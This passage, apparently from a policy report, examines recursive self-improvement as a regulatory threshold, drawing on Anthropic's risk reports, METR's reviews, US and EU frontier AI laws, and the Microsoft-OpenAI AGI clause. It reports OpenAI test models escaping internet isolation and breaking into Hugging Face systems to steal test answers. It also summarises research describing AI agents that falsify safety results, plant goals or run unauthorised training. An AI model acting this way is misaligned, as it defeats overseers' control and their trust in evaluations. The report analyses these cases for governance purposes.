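A threshold set at double the usual pace of progress is at least reached earlier than one set at five times that pace. Six months at double the pace bring a year's worth of progress, only half a year more than usual. Anthropic can also act on an expected doubling without waiting several months to confirm it. But an ordinary measurement error can determine which side of the threshold a company falls on.

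### The February report and the staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force. It added that confidently ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. In its risk report that month, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research in any field.

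METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence came from a survey of staff about how they used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its framing and answer options were poor, and that METR's earlier research had shown how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. More fundamentally, the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

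METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Its agreement rested on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated an important field. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, updated for those changes, still found the report's support for its conclusion inadequate.

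Anthropic had probably reached the right answer, but a reader could not tell that from its argument. This was tolerable while the model was far from the threshold, because even a crude method can detect a large gap. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other kinds of evidence that would show a change earlier.

### The August report in two versions

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy. METR's review covered the models of 15 July, a week after the new wording took effect. The new wording probably did not change the result, because it matters mainly when progress is steady or slowing, and Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

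In the public version, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). But SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability.

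METR also read a private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR thought that calling the result roughly two would have been more informative than calling it less than two.

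If the true figure was 1.97, the public statement was accurate, but "not yet" left out how close the company was to 2 and probably led readers to imagine a larger gap. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is also far too small to measure, since METR's later estimates varied by much more than that depending on the method.

In its review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because faster research may bring dangerous capabilities sooner, and a good warning should come while the existing models are still fairly safe.

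Anthropic's other statements in those months are hard to reconcile. In September, as Mowshowitz notes, its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, although its private estimate in August had been close to two. In early November it told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Each statement could be true, since two is more than 1.5, but someone who followed only the public ones would have thought the company approached the threshold much later than it did.

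After reading METR's wider assessment of the company, Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. The policy leaves room to disagree, and Anthropic decides which period to use as the baseline. METR compared the current pace with the trend from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas Anthropic's definition uses the fastest pace it sustained before AI was contributing much. Suppose that its models' scores rose by 15 points a year on average but by 18 during the fastest three generations. A current rate of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest rate. AI may also have contributed to progress in 2025, in which case the right baseline is earlier and perhaps slower.

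### Who has to prove what

In August, Anthropic thought it plausible that its pace had more than doubled, and METR later came to much the same view. Whether that counts as crossing the threshold depends on the burden of proof, which Anthropic had also changed. Its 2024 policy required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold. A company that estimated its acceleration at just below twofold could hardly have made that case for a twofold threshold. Under the current policy, Anthropic has crossed the threshold only if it determines that it has. This change probably mattered more in August than the edits to the definition of doubling. In its cybersecurity announcement, OpenAI took the more cautious approach and treated a failure to rule out the Critical level as important in itself.

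The burden of proof also affects who gets to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if the company has concluded that a model is past the threshold and the public version of the risk report leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not properly judge its conclusions. A second opinion is most useful when the company is unsure whether a model has crossed, but the policy does not require one then. METR was able to review the August report because Anthropic chose to let it.

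Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer approve each risk report and make the final decision on any development plans that follow from it. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to demand an outside review. The Next Web reported that the Trust had not demanded one for the August report, and Mowshowitz recommended in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it at least do so next time.

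The consequences of crossing a threshold can influence these judgements. Anthropic's threshold brings extra scrutiny and work that is mostly under way, so the company has relatively little to lose by admitting it has crossed. At OpenAI's Critical level, the company would have to stop its most valuable work for an unknown period. A company facing a halt has much more reason to find that a generation was slightly too small or that the acceleration has not lasted long enough, and OpenAI's wording would allow either finding. This can happen without bad faith, because people who want to continue will tend to find the reassuring interpretation more convincing.

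### The case for discretion

Anthropic has good reasons to avoid fixed tests. It argues that predefined tests can miss new risks or be triggered well before there is any danger, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one in advance. Experience supports this, since a policy tied to SWE-bench, or to the evaluations that had saturated by August, would have stopped working. Anthropic also found that listing exact safeguards for future models was too rigid, so it now sets out what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

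The drawback is that outsiders then need to see the argument and the evidence behind it. Anthropic's policy allows it to redact risk reports for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, and in some other cases. The company promises to disclose each redaction and, where possible, explain it briefly. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence in METR's assessment of the company's research. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing commercially sensitive details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

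This argument has some force, because publishing a method for speeding up AI research could cause the acceleration that the threshold is meant to detect. But a company protecting its lead would make the same argument, and readers who cannot see the redacted material cannot tell which motive is behind it. The problem is worst for this threshold because the evidence of a speedup is often a description of how to achieve it.

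Confidential review partly solves the problem. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto publication or remove any passage. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions during its checks. They had relied only on the internal report, though. When METR examined the company's research data in more depth, it learned much more but could publish a smaller share of the evidence.

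Employees are another check. Those who see the complete risk report can notice if the public version is misleading, although they also have a stake in the company's success. Anthropic promises to share the complete report with at least 200 employees. Until July it had promised it to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because the company was growing and some of the information was highly sensitive. Anthropic also lets staff report possible violations anonymously and will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly.

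Anthropic's policy acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. It recommends that third parties, rather than the companies themselves, decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. This could happen under national regulation, which different countries would try to harmonise.

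## Do laws and proposed laws use the concept?

No frontier AI law in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union uses recursive self-improvement as a trigger. Whether these laws cover a developer depends mainly on how much computation went into its models and, in the three states, on its revenue. European guidance treats self-improvement as a risk that companies should assess. A draft bill in the US Congress in late 2026 would let a regulator limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

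### Compute and revenue in three states

California acted first, in September 2025. Its law, reproduced in the AGORA archive as *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 8,000 years to perform that many, and 10,000 such chips would need less than ten months.

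Anyone who trains a frontier model has to publish a short report when releasing it and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days. Frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must also publish and follow a safety framework. They must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months.

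The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute, according to a client alert on the legal news site JD Supra. It also covered smaller models that a developer made by distillation, or training on a larger model's knowledge or outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. The governor signed that version in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has California's two numbers and no distillation clause. Distillation is a simple way for one model to help make another, so the clause was probably the closest any of the three states came to a trigger based on AI building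 AI.

Illinois adopted the same two numbers in July 2026. It also requires an independent audit every year, which the other two states do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register from January 2027 but don't have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until January 2028.

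SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, and it lists what the department should consider. The test for whether the law applies should be simple, a developer should preferably be able to tell the result before training a model, and outsiders should be able to check it. Compute does fairly well on all three criteria, because a developer plans the size of a training run in advance and an outsider who knows how many chips ran for how long can estimate the total. RSI would do badly, because a developer cannot know before training a model how much that model will speed up its research, and even METR's study inside Anthropic produced only a rough estimate.

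The revenue test serves a different purpose by exempting smaller companies behind the frontier. A compute threshold alone would exempt fewer of them each year. Only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### How self-improvement can slip past these numbers

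Compute measures the resources used to train a model, and self-improvement makes it a weaker guide to what the model can do. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a capability that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train this year will take about 7 × 10^25 next year. A new model with that capability would then no longer count as a frontier model in any of the three states. This will happen sooner as AI gets better at finding efficient methods.

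The leading companies will remain covered as long as they keep training larger models. But their frameworks need to apply only to their frontier models, so a small, efficient model built to do AI research could fall outside them. The definitions count the compute used for training and for later modifications such as fine-tuning, but do not mention the compute used for experiments or for running research agents, which would rise if AI took over more of the research.

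The revenue test leaves another gap. A startup funded by investors could train a model with more than 10^26 operations and use it only to build the next one, without having to publish a framework or report on internal use until it had large sales. It would still have to report serious incidents. California's legislators anticipated some of this, writing that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further legislation.

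### What the state laws require companies to look for

The three laws define catastrophic risk, in almost the same words, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

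Self-improvement and automated AI research do not appear in these definitions, or in the duties to publish and report. A large developer has to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But if AI doubled the pace of the developer's research, that would not be a catastrophic risk in itself, and the developer would have to mention it only if it concluded that faster research made one of the listed disasters more likely.

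Loss of control appears twice, as a risk to assess and as an incident to report. The reporting duty is narrow. A developer whose model started an unauthorised training run without causing harm would have to report it only if the model had used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Recursive self-improvement has some indirect legal force, because the laws require large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic capabilities. If a company includes a self-improvement threshold in its framework and then ignores it, California can fine the company up to $1 million. But the company can change the threshold, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

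Illinois will make it harder for a company to quietly ignore its own threshold. Auditors will check whether the company follows its framework, and they must get all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents. They could in principle examine the kind of evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment, but state officials will receive a redacted audit report.

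### Europe lists self-improvement as a risk

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets its threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The preamble describes compute as an approximation of capability, and the figure is expected to change over time. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its autonomy, benchmark results and number of users.

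The preamble to the EU AI Act mentions models that copy themselves or train other models among the risks to consider. Companies that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance from July 2025, must assess the risk of losing control of a model. The Code names self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI models as possible causes, and it lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities that could lead to systemic risk. But it doesn't set a level of self-improvement or research automation at which further duties begin.

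The European rules are weak on internal use because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the market. According to the preamble, a model used purely for internal processes can fall outside the Act if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that kept its best research model to itself might be able to rely on this, although it would probably have to show that the research was not essential to the products it sells.

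| Concept | California, New York and Illinois | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement | Not in the definitions or duties | Risk to assess |
| Automated AI research | Not in the definitions or duties | Risk to assess |
| Internal use | Risk to assess, with regular summaries to the state | Partly covered, mainly for models that also reach the market |
| Loss of control | Risk to assess, and a trigger for incident reports | Risk to assess |

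### Three bills in Congress

The Trump administration has focused on beating China in AI and removing regulation it considers an obstacle, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Members of Congress have nevertheless proposed three serious frontier AI bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared on 4 December. None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

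The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the July version, which went to committee on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It also used a threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model (Lori Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). It sorted developers by revenue and by spending on AI development over the previous three years (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A large developer had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

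The bill counted expenditure, which helps cover companies that spend heavily before they sell much, but it also required revenue, so a startup with none would not have qualified as large. The July version did not list self-improvement among its catastrophic risks, but it counted any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt.

That version let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. They were supposed to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but those advances would often be a reason to lower the threshold, since better algorithms let a smaller training run produce an equally dangerous model. A higher threshold makes sense if the aim is to cover only the few largest developers, but it would exempt more of the efficient models that successful self-improvement would produce. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte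 as a formal sponsor. The revised version is the least prescriptive of the three and has no binding federal safety standards.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the checks. Researchers often use a new model before its release, so it could already be helping to build its successor by the time it is checked.

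The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy announced its outline on 19 November (Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to deal directly with recursive self-improvement.

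The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, would have the power to make companies specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

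These powers cover the two things people usually mean by RSI, acceleration and autonomy. They have an advantage over a single trigger based on the term, because nobody has to decide whether RSI has begun. CAISI could limit growth while AI was still speeding up research only modestly, or require human oversight in a laboratory whose progress was slow.

The limit on growth would still need a unit. Suppose CAISI allowed 50% growth a year. If a company's models went from a time horizon of 10 hours to 40, they would have grown by 300% and broken the limit. But the same models might have risen only from 150 to 165 points on a combined index, which is 10% growth and within the limit.

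Inputs are easier to count, but limiting them may not slow the feedback. Suppose CAISI allowed a company to increase its training compute no more than threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency also tripled, effective compute would grow ninefold. If research agents then raised efficiency growth to ninefold, effective compute would grow 27-fold, and the company would still be within the limit. CAISI would also have to restrict the compute used to run those agents.

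In June the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised a related objection to a frontier developer's proposal for federal regulation, which was that the proposal depended on metrics for RSI and loss of control that did not yet exist. The Institute was mainly concerned that Congress could override state laws at once, while the measurements meant to replace them took years to develop. The three current bills would leave stronger state laws in place, which removes much of that danger, but CAISI would still need the measurements.

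Timing is also the biggest problem Hashim and colleagues see in the SAFE draft. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

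### What counts as human approval?

In March 2024, researchers at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing proposed a much simpler rule than any of these bills. The group, which included winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, called for a red line: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. This includes creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so the rule would cover a model that trains a separate successor.

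The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 public figures signed in September 2025, asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026 but left the choice of limits to them. Its organisers' examples included a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation. This version does not require human assistance, and "significantly" adds another boundary to define.

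Both versions rely on approval, which could mean approving a research goal, a training run, each change to the code or only the finished model. In the A-Evolve-Training experiment, people set the limits and then left the system to run. If approval at the start is enough, the experiment met the approval requirement, but it is hard to argue that people assisted with the later rounds of training. Frontier developers in 2026 would comply if approving the goals and the final model is enough. If a person has to understand and approve every improvement, some developers may already have crossed the red line, because AI writes most of their code and helps to review it.

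Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, acknowledge that the criteria for meaningful approval are unclear. Their paper came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, government and civil society. It describes how AI agents might falsify the results of safety experiments, insert bugs into code or plant dangerous goals in training data. A person could then give explicit approval after carefully reading false evidence.

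The paper therefore recommends four safeguards:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even when AI does the work.
2. They should be able to detect AI agents that seriously misuse compute, for example by starting unauthorised training runs.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research.
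4. They should have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing critical AI software.

The first safeguard requires understanding, whereas the red line requires only approval. Developers should not rely on AI to assess the safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust the AI. Understanding is a higher standard than approval, but an inspector would find it harder to check than a signature.

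The first two safeguards should be in place by the time AI agents automate most of a company's internal research and engineering. Clymer and colleagues define that point as when losing the AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half the engineers and researchers. The two losses are about equal if AI doubles what each person produces. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, which means they would lose three-quarters of their output without AI. Kwa's estimate of 2.8 implies a loss of nearly two-thirds. On either figure, Anthropic had passed this point by spring 2026, while people still chose its research problems.

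The other two safeguards have a later deadline, which may never arrive. It is the point at which AI agents could rapidly improve themselves or other systems (within a year, for example) until they could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. The agents would have to do this with less than 100 times the training compute of frontier developers and with help from at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Clymer and colleagues propose no metric for this point because it is hard to tell whether a gradual improvement will continue. They call both thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

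State law now covers part of the last two safeguards. When the paper appeared in 2025, the American and British AI safety institutes had no way to track models that companies used only internally. Large developers now have to send California summaries of their internal risk assessments, but usually only every three months. If research moved twice as fast as before, six months' worth of progress could happen between summaries. The states also require companies to describe how they protect unreleased models from theft, but do not set a minimum level of security.

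The SAFE draft could make the first safeguard legally binding if CAISI decided that "meaningful" oversight requires people to understand the work they approve. If CAISI instead accepted a signature on an AI-written summary, a company could comply even if nobody there knew how its next model was developed.

Existing regulation therefore depends very little on the concept of RSI. If everyone stopped using the term, the same companies would have the same duties under the three state laws, except where a company had written a self-improvement threshold into its own framework. European companies would have one fewer named cause of loss of control to consider. Even the SAFE draft would give CAISI powers over growth, inputs and oversight that it could use without deciding whether a laboratory had reached RSI.

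## What goes wrong when a rule depends on a contested boundary?

In November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for automated research, but it was not obvious what followed from this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the announcement through the filings for the company's stock market listing. On 2 November Anthropic warned that it might soon meet the threshold. On 10 November it wrote that it had, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the judgement uncertain.

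Both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic promises a full outside review of a heavily redacted risk report only when it has concluded that a model has crossed the threshold. If the company has crossed it but none of its models has, it is unclear whether the policy requires the review. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

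### Too broad or too narrow

The loosest definition of RSI includes any use of AI to build better AI. A rule based on it would apply to a student who uses a coding assistant to train a small model, and to every company that filters training data with a language model. No regulator could inspect them all, so officials would have to choose whom to pursue, and their enforcement policy would set the boundary in practice.

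A trigger that requires full autonomy would exempt ordinary tool use, but a developer could avoid it by keeping a person nominally in charge. Suppose AI agents propose 1,000 changes a week to the next model's training, and one employee has to approve each of them. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 2.4 minutes per change. The feedback from one model to the next could be very strong, and the company could still truthfully report that a human had approved every change.

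If the rule measures only human involvement, lawmakers can reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other. Anthropic's policy adds a test of pace for this reason, but pace is hard to measure early enough to act on.

### Late warnings and unverifiable forecasts

In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before. Much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators, such as benchmark trends, so a duty triggered by a clear trend starts after the work it should have governed.

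Counting an expected doubling, as Anthropic does, avoids some of the delay, but outsiders can't check a forecast as they can a result. Anthropic redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment. As Zinner notes, the filing also omits which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, and when. A company could also announce next spring that it no longer expected a doubling, and outsiders couldn't show that either forecast was unreasonable.

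### One estimate, several answers

The wording of a trigger can matter more than the measurement. If a law imposed a duty at an acceleration of 2, for example, METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic would fall below the threshold, but its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would include it.

We can turn the interval into a probability by assuming that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 1.9 and that its logarithm follows a bell curve (a log-normal distribution). On the log scale, the top of the interval, 2.8, is then 1.96 standard deviations above the estimate, so one standard deviation is ln(2.8/1.9)/1.96, or about 0.20. The trigger, 2, is only ln(2/1.9), or about 0.05, above the estimate. That is a quarter of a standard deviation, so the chance that Anthropic has crossed the trigger is about 40%.

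| What the law asks | Figure to compare with 2 | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Is the best estimate at least 2? | 1.9 | Off |
| Has the regulator proved a crossing? | 1.5, the bottom of the interval | Off |
| Has the company ruled out a crossing? | 2.8, the top of the interval | On |
| Is the part caused by AI enough for a doubling? | 1.7 | Off |
| Is the pace at least twice what it would be without AI? | 1.6 | Off |

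The last two rows use METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The excess over the old pace is 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. Adding this to the old pace of 1 gives 1.72. Alternatively, the remaining 0.18 would have happened anyway, so the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and the actual pace of 1.9 is about 1.6 times that. Under Anthropic's own policy, the whole 1.9 would count, because the test is only whether automation plausibly explains a substantial part of a doubling.

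With the same relative uncertainty, the company could rule out a crossing only if the estimate were below about 1.4, and a regulator could prove one only if it were above about 2.5. Between those values, whether the duty applies depends on who bears the burden of proof.

The 40% figure depends on uncertain assumptions. The calculation centres the curve on 1.9, but METR's interval is lopsided even on a logarithmic scale, where its midpoint is 2.05. Centring the curve on 2.05 raises the chance of a crossing to about 56%, which would also trigger the rule that uses the best estimate. The calculation also omits the wider range of results METR got using different methods of analysis, uses METR's baseline and treats a rough guess about AI's share as exact.

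### Who chooses the reading

With this much room for interpretation, much depends on who applies the rule. At Anthropic, the responsible scaling officer's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". Someone could apply the rule in bad faith, but even people acting in good faith may be unsure whether the threshold has been crossed. METR called a crossing by mid-July plausible, yet most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not happened.

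A company can also move the boundary as its models approach it. Anthropic once planned to strengthen its safeguards when a model could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 it made that capability a checkpoint for further testing instead, because it had decided that the level it first had in mind did not require the stronger safeguards. When it loosened its pause commitment in February 2026, a board member contrasted the new approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", Semafor reported. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework when its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds.

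Some of these changes were probably improvements, because a company learns more about a capability as its models get closer to it. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company made a change because it learned something or because the change was convenient. Mowshowitz expects a frontier laboratory to change or ignore a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects laboratories to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it technically has not. If he is right, the written threshold makes little difference in either case.

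A company could avoid a law by rearranging its work. Suppose a law applies when AI performs more than half of a laboratory's research tasks, and AI performs 60 out of 100. If the company reclassifies 25 of the AI's tasks as product engineering, AI performs 35 of the remaining 75, or 47%, and the law no longer applies. The company could also divide the research between two subsidiaries. In Burtsev's model, two laboratories can be above the threshold together while each is below it alone, so both subsidiaries could accurately report weak feedback.

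The trigger can discourage companies from measuring their models. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of "determining" that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than the models it has already analysed. The 30 days start when the company reaches that conclusion, not when the model acquires the capability, so a company that doesn't investigate doesn't have to publish. In 2026 Anthropic did investigate and gave METR unusual access. If METR's finding had carried a legal penalty, Anthropic would have been worse off than a competitor that hadn't measured anything.

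Requiring companies to rule out a crossing reverses this incentive, because a company without data cannot do so. But companies then have a reason to prefer whichever method gives the lowest figure, and METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 shows how much the figures can differ.

### The AGI clause

The closest precedent is a commercial contract that for years made Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depend on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to cover its costs. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition leaves open which work counts, how much of it is "most", and who makes the comparison.

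A 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a sum of money. According to documents described by The Information, which Willison quotes at second hand, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test was more precise, but it no longer measured generality. A narrow product that sold extremely well could have met it, and a very general system in a competitive market might have failed. The test still required judgement, because the systems reportedly only had to be capable of generating the profits.

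Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached AGI, according to Fortune (2025). It had a financial reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would end important rights held by Microsoft. A developer that would have to halt its work after crossing a boundary would instead have a reason to delay the declaration. The same vague boundary can therefore be declared crossed too early or too late, depending on what happens to the company that crosses it.

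The companies then agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, as Microsoft (2025) announced that October. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run through 2032, even if AGI arrived earlier. The announcement did not specify the panel's criteria or members, and it described no way to start the process without a declaration from OpenAI.

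In February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, and six months after agreeing to the panel arrangement, they replaced the agreement. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. OpenAI shares revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from that phrase that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder also reported that it had been removed.

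The companies said the change would give them flexibility and certainty, and they may have had other commercial reasons for it. Still, two parties with expert lawyers, access to the technology and billions of dollars at stake eventually chose dates over a definition. A safety rule can't simply do the same. Payments can end in 2030 whatever AI can do by then, but a safeguard against a dangerous capability has to be in place when the capability arrives.

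### Was it "Critical"?

In July 2026, a public dispute arose over OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires the same halt as the one for self-improvement. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with certain safeguards disabled to measure their true abilities. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that the models got around the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to the test, according to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*.

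A model reaches the Critical level if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought the models had qualified on a plain reading. But he conceded that OpenAI could dispute this, because it was unclear whether the flaws the models exploited were severe enough. The most severe flaws might give an attacker deep control of a computer's operating system.

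That objection does not affect the test for new attacks, which does not mention severity. OpenAI would have to argue instead that the target was not well defended, that the attack was not new, or that the models had received more than a general goal. It made none of these arguments to Nolan. Asked whether the models had met the Critical standard, a spokesperson promised a technical report once a review was complete. None of that report's ten sections is about this question.

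Critics had already accused OpenAI in February of leaving out safeguards that the framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to work alone for long periods, which the model had not demonstrated. Johnson argued that OpenAI could no longer use this defence after the July incident, because the models involved reportedly worked alone for days.

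Axios reported that in August OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, after judging that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level. These steps did not settle whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

Everyone in the July dispute could start from an event that had happened, and they argued mostly about words. In a dispute over self-improvement, the two sides would have the same problems with wording and would also disagree about the measurements.

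### Rules, standards and fair notice

Lawyers distinguish between rules, whose content lawmakers settle in advance, and standards, whose content a court or official supplies when applying them. A limit of 10^26 training operations is a rule, and a duty to take reasonable care is a standard. "Twice the normal pace of AI progress" is in practice closer to a standard, even though it contains a number, because someone still has to choose the baseline, the scale and the method before anyone can apply it.

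Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and must not invite arbitrary enforcement. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid various rates for the same work, and nobody could tell where a locality ended. A criminal law against doubling the pace of AI progress would have a similar defect if it did not define the baseline.

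Courts tolerate vaguer wording when the penalty is civil. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court also allowed more vagueness in economic regulation, because businesses can be expected to consult the law before they act and may be able to ask for clarification. A frontier developer with a large legal department fits that description, so a civil fine for crossing an imprecise threshold would be easier to defend than a prison sentence.

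### How vague laws become workable

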